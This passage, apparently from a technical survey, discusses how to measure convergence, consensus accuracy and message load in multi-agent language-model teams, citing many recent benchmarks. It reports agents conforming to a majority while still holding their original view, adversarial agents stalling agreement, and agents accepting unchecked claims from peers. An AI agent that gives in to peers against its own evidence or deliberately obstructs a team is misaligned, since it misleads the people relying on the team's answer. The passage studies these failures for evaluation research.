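Ruan and colleagues compared Aegean with a system that set a limit on rounds in advance and waited for every agent in each round. Aegean used 1,300 output tokens per grade-school problem instead of 5,700. On olympiad problems it used 64,800 instead of 73,800, a much smaller reduction in percentage terms. With commercial models, Aegean took 8.0 seconds instead of 49.2 on the grade-school problems and 199 instead of 544 on the olympiad problems. Its accuracy was at most 2.5 percentage points lower.

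The paper's largest speedup over a six-round limit is 20-fold, on contest problems under the heaviest load. These time savings do not measure convergence alone, because Aegean also cancels agents that are still working once enough others agree. On the contest problems, the slowest model took 371 seconds per round and the fastest took 6, so not waiting for slow models saves a lot of time even if the number of rounds stays the same.

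Aegean's proof that answers never get worse assumes an agent that reads several solutions will produce one at least as good as the best of them. The paper's test casts doubt on this assumption, because Llama 3.1-8B solved only 54.4% of the contest problems after reading solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which solved 70%.

A researcher can apply such a rule to a finished log without repeating the run. In the depot run above, a rule with α = 7 and β = 2 would stop in round 3, and one with α = 8 would stop in round 6.

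Another approach, from *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026), uses a language model as a judge to score the agents' closeness after each round. A statistical test combines the scores and labels the run "consensus", "no consensus" or, if it is still undecided at the round limit, "capped". On grade-school math, this took about 4 model calls instead of the 15 in a five-round debate, with 97% accuracy instead of 99%. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, 99.5% of runs reached the eight-round limit because the judge's scores could not distinguish useful agreement from unhelpful agreement. The method then used about twice as many model calls as the five-round debate.

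### Runs that never finish

Suppose two systems each complete ten runs with a ten-round limit:

- System 1 converges in six runs, after 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 8 rounds.
- System 2 converges in nine runs, after 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 9 and 9 rounds.

System 2 matched System 1's time on all six runs that System 1 finished, and it also finished three that System 1 did not. Averaging only finished runs still makes System 1 look faster, at 5.0 rounds against 6.3, but only because System 2's average includes those three slower runs while System 1's excludes its failures.

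If every timeout counts as ten rounds, the order reverses, with System 1 averaging 7.0 rounds and System 2 averaging 6.7. This is fairer, but the result depends on the limit. With an eight-round limit, both systems would average 6.2. With a 20-round limit, the averages would be 11.0 and 7.7 if the unfinished runs still did not converge.

A survival curve shows the share of runs that have not yet converged at each point in time, rather than reducing the runs to one number. Medical researchers use such curves to show what share of patients are still alive at each point after a treatment.

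| After round | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 90% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| System 2 | 90% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |

The systems are identical through round 8, and the entire difference arises in round 9. The area under each curve up to the limit equals the average with timeouts counted as ten, so a researcher who needs a single number can report that average and the limit.

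Survival methods can also handle a run that ends early for an unrelated reason, such as a server failure. The standard Kaplan–Meier estimate counts the run as unfinished until the failure and leaves it out of later rounds. Suppose seven of ten runs remain unfinished after round 4, and a server failure then ends one of them. If one of the other six converges in round 5, the estimated share of runs still unfinished falls from 70% to 70% × 5/6 ≈ 58%.

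A run that stops early can be left out only if it stopped for a reason unrelated to how the team was doing. If a team uses up its tokens in a long argument, leaving out the run would make the system look better than it is. That run should count as not having converged by the round limit, as should a run in which the agents give up while they still disagree.

### Stopping too early or too late

Some teams of agents have trouble ending a run even when the task is simple. *When 20 Agents Fail to Sort* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAS-BENCH, a benchmark in which a team must sort a list when each agent sees only one segment. The agents communicate by broadcast, direct message or a shared store. Success falls sharply as the team grows. One persistent failure is that agents don't end the task consistently, and the others involve shared state and common conventions.

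Sorting is a good test of whether agents stop at the right time because if one agent submits its segment before a late message arrives with a smaller number, every later position may be wrong. Yang and colleagues improved success with a method called CAMOC, in which agents exchange basic facts about the data early and verify a single final commitment. CAMOC changes several things at once, so the overall improvement doesn't isolate the effect of better stopping.

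Answering too soon was also the most common failure in Silo-Bench, even though the prompt included a warning against premature submission.

Agents can also fail to stop. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes endless loops with no valid end condition from runs that continue after the end condition is met. In one example, an agent ended its own work but the program kept running. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, summarizes a study of about 1,600 records of multi-agent runs. In that study, 12.4% of failures came from agents that did not recognize when to stop and 6.2% from stopping too early.

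The log should therefore record why each run ended. Neither a voluntary stop nor a timeout is a reliable sign of the result. In *DeployBench* (2026), which tests single agents on software installation, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had succeeded in 20 of the 25 runs it chose to stop, but GPT-5.4-Mini had succeeded in only 3 of 45. GPT-5.3-Codex had completed the task in 7 of the 16 runs that timed out.

### Fast agreement through conformity

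Agents can also converge quickly by copying each other. In the original depot example, agents that adopt the most common opening answer agree on B after one exchange of messages. Agents that add up the figures converge just as quickly on C, the correct answer.

The first control is to let agents reconsider their answers without any information from peers. Hao and colleagues did this for the questions on which their agents disagreed, and 37% of answers changed. The rate ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus. An agent that moves toward the group may therefore have changed its answer anyway.

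The second control shows agents their peers' answers without the reasons. GPT-4o switched to a peer's answer in 29% of the cases where it had kept its own answer in the first control. In the depot task, a researcher could let agents see votes but no stock figures. If they converge just as fast, the speed is no evidence that they use the figures.

Batra and colleagues ran groups of three agents, using small open models, for 12 rounds. Of the groups that disagreed at the start, 94–99% ended up unanimous, compared with about 36% when agents reconsidered without seeing each other's answers. Communication clearly produced the agreement, but it also made the agents right or wrong together. The effective number of independent voters among three agents is

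3 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between their correctness. After 12 rounds it was 1.02–1.07, so three agreeing agents provided little more evidence than one.

However, the agents did more than count votes. Batra and colleagues separated the messages into answers and reasoning, and found that the reasoning had more influence in the two models for which they report an overall figure. But the agents often seemed to decide before writing any reasoning of their own. When agents that would later change their answer were forced to respond immediately after reading their peers' messages, they already gave the new answer in 49–65% of cases, compared with 13–35% when they reconsidered alone.

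An agent may also agree with the group without being persuaded. *Silent Dissent* (2026) found from the internal activity of four models that agents that gave in to a majority still represented the premise behind their original answer. Small details of the prompt affected how often they gave in. For Qwen3.5-4B, hiding the agent's own earlier answer raised the rate from 8% to 89%. Benchmarks should therefore state whether agents can see their previous answers, since that alone could greatly change how quickly a team appears to converge.

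## Measuring consensus accuracy

Consensus accuracy is the share of all runs that end in agreement on the correct answer. A low score can mean that the agents failed to agree or that they agreed on a wrong answer. A benchmark should therefore also report agreement, validity and correctness separately.

### One hundred depot runs

Suppose the eight depot agents complete 100 runs, each with new stock figures:

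| How the run ended | Runs | Agreement | Validity | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight name the fullest depot, C | 55 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All eight name a wrong depot that some agent proposed at the start | 12 | Yes | Yes | No |
| All eight name a wrong depot that nobody proposed | 3 | Yes | No | No |
| The agents still disagree in round ten | 30 | No | – | – |

The team agreed in 70 of 100 runs and was right in 55 of those. Its accuracy given agreement is 55/70, or 79%, but its consensus accuracy is 55%, because that measure counts all 100 runs. The higher figure leaves out the 30 runs without an answer, and a team could raise it by agreeing only when the draw is easy. It is still useful if a person handles the unresolved cases, because it shows how far to trust the team's agreed answers.

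If the fullest depot doesn't lead in any agent's share, no agent proposes it at the start, and a validity rule that accepts only opening proposals would reject the correct answer. For such draws, a benchmark should treat any of the four depots as valid and rely on the correctness score.

The obvious baseline is a vote among the agents before any discussion. If their most common opening answer is right in 60 of the 100 runs, a program that counted those answers would beat the team by five percentage points, with no messages exchanged.

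A team can score lower than an initial vote among its agents even when discussion improves their answers, because the team needs unanimity while the vote needs only a most common answer. A researcher can check whether discussion helped by repeating the vote at the end. If the most common final answer is right in 14 of the 30 unresolved runs, the final vote scores 69%, nine points above the initial vote. In that case, discussion improved the answers, and the team scored lower because its agents often failed to reach unanimity.

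Researchers call several of these rules "accuracy". *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) takes the answer from the first round in which all agents agree, or the final majority answer if they never do, and compares it with the majority answer before discussion. Silo-Bench reports the share of agents that are right. The same depot runs can score 55%, 69% or 79% depending on the rule, so readers should check which rule each paper uses before comparing results.

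Open-ended answers also make consensus accuracy harder to measure, because someone has to decide whether two answers are the same. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes groups that treated different dates, values or claims as equivalent, and groups that appeared to agree while a real conflict remained. Requiring answers in a fixed format that a program can compare avoids most of these problems.

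### AgentsNet and agreement by default

In AgentsNet, which Grötschla and colleagues published in July 2025, each agent could write only to its neighbors in the network. Teams had one round more than twice the network's diameter for consensus and leader election, enough for information to cross the network and return, and four to six rounds for the other tasks. The table gives the share of instances solved by each of four of the ten models.

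| Task | Solved if | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | All agents choose the same value, 0 or 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Leader election | Exactly one agent claims to be the leader | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Matching | Agents pair up until no two neighbors are both free | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Coloring | No two neighbors join the same group | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
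| Vertex cover | Every link has a coordinator at one end, and no coordinator is superfluous | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

These models are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The scoring rule still matters because researchers continue to use the benchmark.

Agents that all answer 1 by default pass the consensus task without talking, and they have no starting values to exchange anyway. If each of n agents independently answers 1 with probability p, the chance that all of them agree is

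pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

For 16 agents, this is 85% if p is 0.99 and 98% if p is 0.999. Copies of one model may well have defaults that strong. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on a software project, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch (a separate line of work on the code), although they could have picked any name.

Agents that share a default answer will reach consensus but fail at coloring, where neighbors have to differ. This may explain part of the gap between GPT-4.1 mini's 0.99 on consensus and 0.05 on coloring. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the same model scored 0.86 in leader election, which a team fails if all its agents answer alike. All-or-nothing scoring also lowers coloring scores more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's agents avoided a clash on 96% of links, but a single clash fails the whole instance.

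With Gemini 2.0 Flash, scores on all five tasks dropped to near zero at 100 agents. For consensus, this drop doesn't show whether the agents were coordinating, because agents that ignored each other could produce a similar one. If each agent independently answered 1 with probability 0.97, all would agree in 61% of runs with 16 agents and in 5% with 100.

*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) describes the consensus task as a test of "long-range information propagation". But agents can agree without exchanging any information, so a high score is not evidence of propagation. A no-communication baseline would show how often agents agree by default. Giving each agent a starting value would also help if the team had to find the value that most agents started with, because the agents would then have to communicate. A validity check, which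 only requires the answer to be some agent's starting value, would not be enough. Among 16 random zeros and ones, both values almost always occur, so agents that always answer 1 would still pass.

Another weakness in the transcripts is that agents tend to believe what their neighbors tell them. In one vertex cover run with o4-mini, all four agents could write to one another, and three had agreed on a plan. In the last round, the fourth wrongly told them that the network was a star with itself at the center. Two agents believed this and one noticed the contradiction, so they followed different plans and failed.

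Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues returned to coloring, matching and vertex cover with teams of 16 agents in *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination* (2026). A conventional program solved every instance, while teams using Gemini 2.5 Flash failed some of them. Gemini's coloring improved most when its agents received pseudocode for parts of a known algorithm. The complete algorithm was not always better, and for matching it led to larger errors than no guidance. The other two models tested were Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B. None of the three is current, so the study doesn't show how current models would do.

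### Agreeing on a number

In a March 2026 test by Berdoz and colleagues, agents must agree on one of the random numbers between 0 and 50 that they started with. This rule makes it much harder to succeed by defaulting to the same number. If eight agents always answered 25, one of them would have started with 25, making the answer valid, in only about 15% of runs.

In each round, every agent read a summary of the previous round, broadcast a number with a short justification, and then voted on whether to stop. The teams had 4, 8 or 16 agents and used Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two small open models. Without adversaries, 41.6% of runs ended in valid consensus. Most of the failures were timeouts after 50 rounds, and the agents rarely settled on a forbidden number.

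| Comparison, no adversaries present | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt mentions possible adversaries | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt without that warning | 75.4% |
| Teams of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Teams of 16, both models | 33.3% |

Removing the warning also halved the convergence time. Berdoz and colleagues describe the second prompt as omitting any reference to adversaries, but it includes statements that there are none and that agents should trust each other. The 16-point difference is therefore between agents that were warned and agents that were reassured. A prompt that didn't mention adversaries might have given a result in between.

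The effect of team size is less certain. The paper reports 600 runs, but its 12 configurations of 25 runs each add up to only 300. With 100 runs per team size, a drop from 46.6% to 33.3% is close to what chance alone could produce.

In the adversarial runs, one to four Byzantine agents joined eight honest agents using Qwen3-14B. Even one Byzantine agent greatly reduced the rate of valid consensus, and in some configurations every run timed out. Invalid consensus remained rare. Berdoz and colleagues conclude that the adversaries mainly prevented agreement and seldom steered the team to a bad value.

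### How the stopping rule adds to the stalling

Part of this stalling comes from the stopping rule, because the required two-thirds vote is two-thirds of the whole team, adversaries included. The adversaries' prompt advises them that voting to continue is usually best. If they follow this advice, the honest agents have to supply every vote:

| Adversaries | All agents | Stop votes needed | Honest agents that can hold out |
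|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

With three or more adversaries, a single cautious honest agent can keep the run going until it times out. The simulator then records no consensus, even if all eight honest agents have held the same number for 40 rounds. The score therefore depends on both whether agents reach agreement and whether they recognize it.

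The instructions make it harder for agents to recognize consensus. Honest agents should vote to stop once all honest agents propose the same number, but they don't know who is honest. Their main prompt also includes the rule that all agents must propose the same value to win. Adversaries can always prevent this, so an agent that follows the main prompt literally would never vote to stop. The voting prompt contradicts that rule, since it includes the statement that malicious agents may never agree "and that's okay".

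A researcher can separate the two abilities by checking the honest agents' numbers in each round, regardless of how they vote, or by dropping the vote. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* ran teams for a fixed number of rounds and looked only at their final numbers. Without attackers, 15 agents using a very small model, Llama 3.2-3B, agreed in 60–90% of runs, depending on the settings. Each figure comes from only ten runs, but together they suggest that the stopping rule doesn't cause all failures. The paper's "valid consensus" means only that honest agents hold the same number, so its rates are not comparable with the 41.6%.

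The stopping rule explains even less of the failure in runs without adversaries, where a quarter of an eight-agent team can hold out. The models' small size is a more likely reason, given the gap between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. But stronger models don't always agree either. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), agents had reasons to prefer different outcomes. Without communication, ChatGPT 5.6-sol never reached consensus in a network of loosely connected clusters. Across the seven models tested, teams typically either agreed by round 30 or stayed split.

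### When the shared facts favor the wrong answer

Hidden-profile tasks have a right answer that is hard to find, unlike tasks that only require agents to agree on a number. Every member of the group knows facts that favor a wrong option, while the facts that favor the right one are scattered among the members. A vote before discussion will usually be wrong, so members have to share facts that only some of them know.

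Psychologists designed these tasks for people, who also struggle with them. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which groups discussed common facts much more than unique ones and found the right solution less often than groups whose members all had the full information.

Anthropic reported a test of this kind in August 2026. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as a hiring or investment decision, and then voted. The majority chose the right option in about 85% of 400 episodes with the best model, Mythos 5, and in 17–36% with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the task itself was not too hard for any of the models.

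If a two-two tie counts as a failure, most of the 17–36% range is below guessing. Four agents that each tossed a coin would give the right option at least three votes in 5 of 16 cases, or 31%. Discussion may still have helped these groups, since the shared facts could have put the accuracy of their opening votes close to zero. Reporting the vote before discussion would show how much they gained.

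*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) measured accuracy before and after discussion. Its benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks. In one of them, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City has supplies, that East Town has shelter and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. But one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. The agents must combine these facts to see that North Hill, which also has a driveway, is the right choice.

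Before discussion, between 8% and 22% of agents were right, depending on the model. After discussion, 30.1% were right across 15 models, compared with 80.7% of single agents that had all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67% after discussion. These figures are shares of agents, so they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's majority votes.

To find out where the groups failed, Li and colleagues changed how agents communicated on 18 of the tasks:

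| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents first exchange facts and doubts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent's facts appear in its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

When the agents could read all the facts, both models nearly always found the answer. The main problem was therefore sharing the facts, not combining them. This is stronger evidence than a count of failures in the logs, because the experiment changed only what the agents could read.

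The HiddenBench result doesn't necessarily carry over to the depot task. Each depot agent knows that it holds only an eighth of the records, while HiddenBench agents don't know that their facts differ from anyone else's. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 was right 23% of the time with the standard prompt, 37% when the prompt told agents that their facts differed and 47% when it told them to share everything. Even telling agents to share everything worked much less well than having a program put the facts into the messages.

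HiddenBench also suggests that larger groups gain less from discussion. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. However, groups of different sizes worked on different tasks, and there were only five tasks for each size above four. The trend also isn't steady, since groups of six gained more than groups of five.

One common cause of such failures is that agents accept an answer without checking it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* found premature consensus in 1,913 records of multi-agent runs. In 1,053 of them, agents treated existing agreement as a reason to agree.

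### Copies that are wrong together

Copies of one model don't make independent mistakes, so their unanimous agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than agreement among independent agents would be. If three agents were each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes were independent, all three would be wrong in only 0.1% of cases.

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) tested this in a version of Hanabi in which each player secretly follows one of two conventions for hints. Three agents read the same record of the opening moves and inferred which convention a player used. The table covers players for whom the record contained some evidence of their convention.

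| Three agents using | One agent wrong | All three wrong | Expected if independent | Equivalent independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.4% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 1.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.5% | 9.0% | 0.15% | 1.11 |
| Different Claude models | 17.4% | 7.5% | 0.5% | 1.48 |

The last column answers the question of how many independent agents with the same error rate would all be wrong equally often. The formula is

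ln(share of cases with all wrong) / ln(error rate of one agent).

Three copies of Opus 5.5 were worth ln 0.090 / ln 0.115 ≈ 1.11 independent agents. Better models made far fewer individual errors, but most of the remaining errors were ones that every copy made. At maximum effort, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens per answer, but three copies were still worth only 1.10 independent agents.

Mixing models helped somewhat. The agents in the mixed group were individually less accurate than the Opus copies, but all three were wrong on the same case less often. The gain is limited because some cases are hard for every model.

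The earlier formula for the effective number of voters among three agents generalizes to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) for N agents, where ρ is again the correlation between them. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) measured correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 among answers from the same model. Eight copies are therefore equivalent to 1.7 independent voters at the lowest correlation and 1.03 at the highest. These results apply to agents that see the same question and evidence. The depot agents' opening answers should be less correlated because their data differ, but after they pool their figures, all eight may make the same mistake in adding them up.

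Different models also share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which used rough numerical estimates, errors correlated at 0.73–0.91 within a model and 0.37–0.60 between models. Debate improved on a single agent by only 2–8%.

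A majority vote can do worse than its best member. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 84.3% accuracy for a vote among 15 models and 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but a correct answer loses the vote if too few models choose it. The comparison slightly favors the single model, because the researchers could identify the best one only after seeing the scores. A fairer test would choose the best model on one set of questions and compare it with the vote on another.

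Benchmarks with known answers can directly measure how often all agents are wrong at once. Alongside consensus accuracy, they should report how often this happened before discussion and how often it would have happened if agents with the same error rates had made their errors independently. If the first figure is much higher than the second, unanimity is weak evidence that an answer is right.

### When nobody knows the right answer

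Some tasks, such as planning a city, have no correct answer. Agreement among the agents doesn't show that their answer is good, since one agent may have dominated or the others may have given in. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how the agents reached agreement.

The agents rate a proposal from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) in each round. A language model scores the quality of each agent's reasoning from 0 to 1. Suppose three agents start with ratings of 2, −1 and 0, move to 2, 1 and 1, and finish at 2, 2 and 2, with every reasoning score equal to 1.

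| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Average change in an agent's rating per round, weighted by reasoning quality | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |
| Responsiveness | How often an agent moves closer to the others' previous average, weighted the same way | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |
| Influence asymmetry | 1 − H/log A | 1 |
| Balance | (1 − largest drop in spread / total drop) × (1 − V/(T − 2)) | 0.38 |

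For influence asymmetry, when one agent moves closer to another's previous rating, the other agent earns credit. H is the entropy of the agents' shares of this credit, which is highest when the shares are equal, and A is the number of agents. Influence asymmetry is 0 if all agents have equal influence and 1 if one agent has all of it, as the first agent does here. For balance, the spread is the standard deviation of the ratings, T is the number of rounds, and V is the number of times the spread switches between shrinking and growing. Sudden agreement and constant wavering both lower the balance score.

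Pitre and colleagues first checked that each measure detects the problem it is meant to detect. They told agents to be dogmatic, to ignore each other, to let one agent dominate or to agree too early. Each instruction lowered the corresponding score by 76–83%, more than it lowered any other score. They reversed the asymmetry score so that higher is better.

They then asked people to choose the better of two debates. Ranking the debates by the average of the four measures matched people's choices 70–75% of the time, whereas ranking them by consensus matched 51–57%, hardly better than chance. But they had told people to consider engagement, responsiveness, fair influence and coherence, which are largely what the four measures are meant to capture, so some of the match is built in.

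A test on 100 exam questions with known answers is more independent. The four measures correlated with correctness at 0.52–0.57, and consensus at 0.17–0.20. When most agents were wrong at first, high-scoring debates reached the right answer in 74% of cases and low-scoring ones in 40%. These results may still exaggerate how useful the measures are, because a team can recover only if agents change their answers, which automatically raises engagement. A judge that recognizes correct reasoning will also give those changes more weight. The models were GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5-14B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old.

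The measures also give better scores to gradual agreement and equal influence among agents. This is reasonable for stakeholders with different interests but wrong for a team that pools facts. If all eight depot agents exchange their figures in round one and switch to C together in round two, their balance score is zero, although no team could do better. If one agent finds an error in the sums and the others accept its correction, influence asymmetry rises even though they were right to accept it.

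A researcher who wants to use such measures on open questions can include similar questions with known answers. If the measures don't predict accuracy on those, there is little reason to trust them on the open questions.

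## Measuring message load and wasted work

Two teams can reach the same consensus accuracy with very different message loads. Message load is the amount of communication a team uses. Researchers can measure it as messages sent, messages delivered, tokens written, tokens read or elapsed time, and the choice affects how efficient a team looks.

### Five counts of the same run

Suppose the eight depot agents each broadcast their figures in each of five rounds. They send 40 messages, and each one reaches the other seven agents, so the channel delivers 280 copies. In a second team, seven agents send their figures to the eighth, the hub, which adds them up and replies to each agent. The table assumes 30 tokens per message.

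| Measure | Five rounds of broadcasts | Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 40 | 14 |
| Messages delivered | 280 | 14 |
| Tokens written | 1,200 | 420 |
| Tokens read, if agents read each message once | 8,400 | 420 |
| First round in which all eight can name C | 2 | 3 |

The hub team sends about a third as many messages as the other team but receives only a twentieth as many. It also takes one more round, because the hub must receive the figures before it can send back the answer.

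The 8,400 tokens are probably an underestimate, because a language-model agent often rereads its whole history in every round. With rereading, each agent has read 7 + 14 + 21 + 28 + 35 = 105 messages by round six, when the last broadcasts arrive. The whole team has then read 25,200 tokens, 21 times as many as it wrote. In *GEMMAS* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025), small teams solving math problems read two to seven times as many tokens as they wrote.

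In Silo-Bench, Liu and colleagues count only the tokens that agents write and divide the total by the number of rounds. A team that writes the same amount per round for twice as many rounds therefore gets the same score, although it has written twice as much in total.

Dividing the total by the number of agents can be even more misleading, because a team can lower its average just by adding a member that does almost nothing. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose, so they call eight the optimum. But total tokens rose throughout, so a single agent used the fewest. Every team had the same application to build, so the total is what matters to whoever pays.

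Teams that use similar numbers of tokens can also differ in elapsed time. Wu and colleagues designed a team in which a coordinator assigns the work and combines the results. The team used about as many tokens as other designs but took longer.

### Communication density

To compare teams of different sizes, Liu and colleagues divide the number of messages by the number of ordered pairs of agents:

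density = messages / (N(N − 1)).

Eight agents form 56 such pairs. The broadcasting team's density is 40/56 = 0.71 if a broadcast counts once and 280/56 = 5.0 if it counts once per recipient. The hub team's density is 14/56 = 0.25 under either count.

Silo-Bench's definition of density refers to messages "successfully transmitted outward", which could mean messages sent or messages delivered. For shared files, it counts each time another agent reads a file, which is closer to a count of deliveries. This ambiguity makes its comparisons between channels hard to interpret. GPT-OSS had a density of 2.25 with direct messages and 0.78 with broadcasts, but if each broadcast counts once, the broadcasting teams may have delivered more messages.

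Higher message density isn't necessarily better. Kim and colleagues found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of their own measure of density, so each doubling added about the same amount. But when they accounted for other features of the teams, density had no detectable effect.

### The least communication a task needs

A raw message count doesn't show how much communication the task required. In 1979, Andrew Yao laid the foundations of communication complexity, the study of how many bits separate parties must exchange to compute a result. Liu and colleagues based Silo-Bench's three levels on this theory. With N agents, finding a maximum takes a number of messages proportional to N, and running totals take N − 1 exchanges along a chain. Sorting takes between about N log N and N² messages.

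The depot task needs at least 14 deliveries, or 2(N − 1) for N agents. Before any agent can know all the figures, each of the other seven must have sent at least one message, which makes seven deliveries. At that point only one agent has the full data, so each of the other seven must still receive at least one more message, which makes another seven. The hub team uses exactly 14.

Five rounds of broadcasts deliver 20 times the minimum number of messages. One round would deliver 56 messages, four times the minimum, but all eight agents would know the answer one round earlier than with a hub. A benchmark should therefore report message load as a multiple of the minimum, together with the convergence time.

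The measured message count and the minimum have to use the same unit. If a broadcast counts as one message, the minimum for eight agents is eight, because each agent has to send at least one. Five rounds in which every agent broadcasts then take 40 messages, or five times the minimum.

If every agent needs all the agents' data to answer, the number of messages sent divided by the minimum needed equals the density times N/2, where N is the number of agents. The table applies this formula to DeepSeek-V3.1's results in Silo-Bench.

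| Agents | Density | Messages per agent | Multiple of 2(N − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.80 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 7.8 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1.19 | 10.7 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 13.7 | 7.2 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 12.3 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 13.9 | 7.0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude from the falling density that agents interact more sparsely in large teams. This is true of the average pair of agents, but each agent sent about five times as many messages in a team of 100 as in a team of two. That figure is approximate because it averages over all tasks, including some that need only N − 1 messages.

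These minimums also don't account for message length. A hub could sort any list with 2(N − 1) messages if each message could hold all the data, so the higher bounds for sorting apply to the amount of data rather than the number of messages. Token counts are the better measure for such tasks.

### How load grows with the team

Doubling a large team roughly quadruples the number of messages if everyone writes to everyone, but only doubles it if all messages go through a hub. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns agents took grew with team size to the power 1.724, so doubling the team would multiply the turns by about 3.3, which is between those two rates.

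Such a curve doesn't show what the extra communication is for. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded 1,902 runs in which up to 16 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote small Python programs. Direct messages at first grew almost with the square of team size, but timestamps showed that much of this growth came from a single round of introductions at the start. In the largest teams, growth leveled off as agents turned to broadcasts.

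Extra agents can also add messages without adding information. When eight agents had to reconstruct a specification split into four parts, four of them held no part. Those four sent 62% of all messages, an average of 13.7 each per run, compared with 8.4 for the agents that held a part. Destefanis and Aste explain that an agent without a part has to ask the others for all four.

Message load can vary a great deal between runs. On this task, Destefanis and Aste collected data on the same configurations twice with the same model and got two incompatible growth rates. A single run therefore gives a poor estimate of a team's load.

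### Load per success

Load per success is the average load per run divided by the success rate, so it reflects both load and reliability. If the broadcasting team succeeds in 60% of runs, it uses 280/0.60 ≈ 467 deliveries per success. A hub team that succeeds in 45% uses 14/0.45 ≈ 31. The load must include failed runs, in which agents can send almost as many messages as in successful ones. In Silo-Bench, agents sent an average of 27.4 messages each in failed runs and 31.2 in successful ones.

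By this measure, the hub team is 15 times as efficient, although it fails more often. Even if it succeeded in only 5% of runs, it would use 280 deliveries per success and still beat the broadcasting team. The fixed rule of always naming depot A would score zero, the best possible result, because it needs no messages.

The measure makes sense if someone can recognize a failed run and repeat it with no loss beyond the extra messages. Otherwise, the harm from failures must be counted too. Suppose a wrong answer is as bad as F extra deliveries. The average total per run, in deliveries, is then 280 + 0.40F for the broadcasting team and 14 + 0.55F for the hub team. Broadcasting has the lower total once F exceeds about 1,770.

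Load per success can also favor a fragile design, because the hub team depends on one agent to do the arithmetic correctly and stay in the team. Liu and colleagues looked for hubs that formed spontaneously, meaning agents that received more than 1.5 times the average number of messages. On their hardest level, teams with a hub never succeeded, while teams without one succeeded in 33.3% of runs. They suggest that the volume of data overwhelmed the hubs. Hubs may also have formed more often in large teams, which rarely succeed anyway, so the comparison doesn't prove that the hubs caused the failures.

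A benchmark should report load and success separately, and compare loads only between teams with similar success rates.

### Channels that a message count misses

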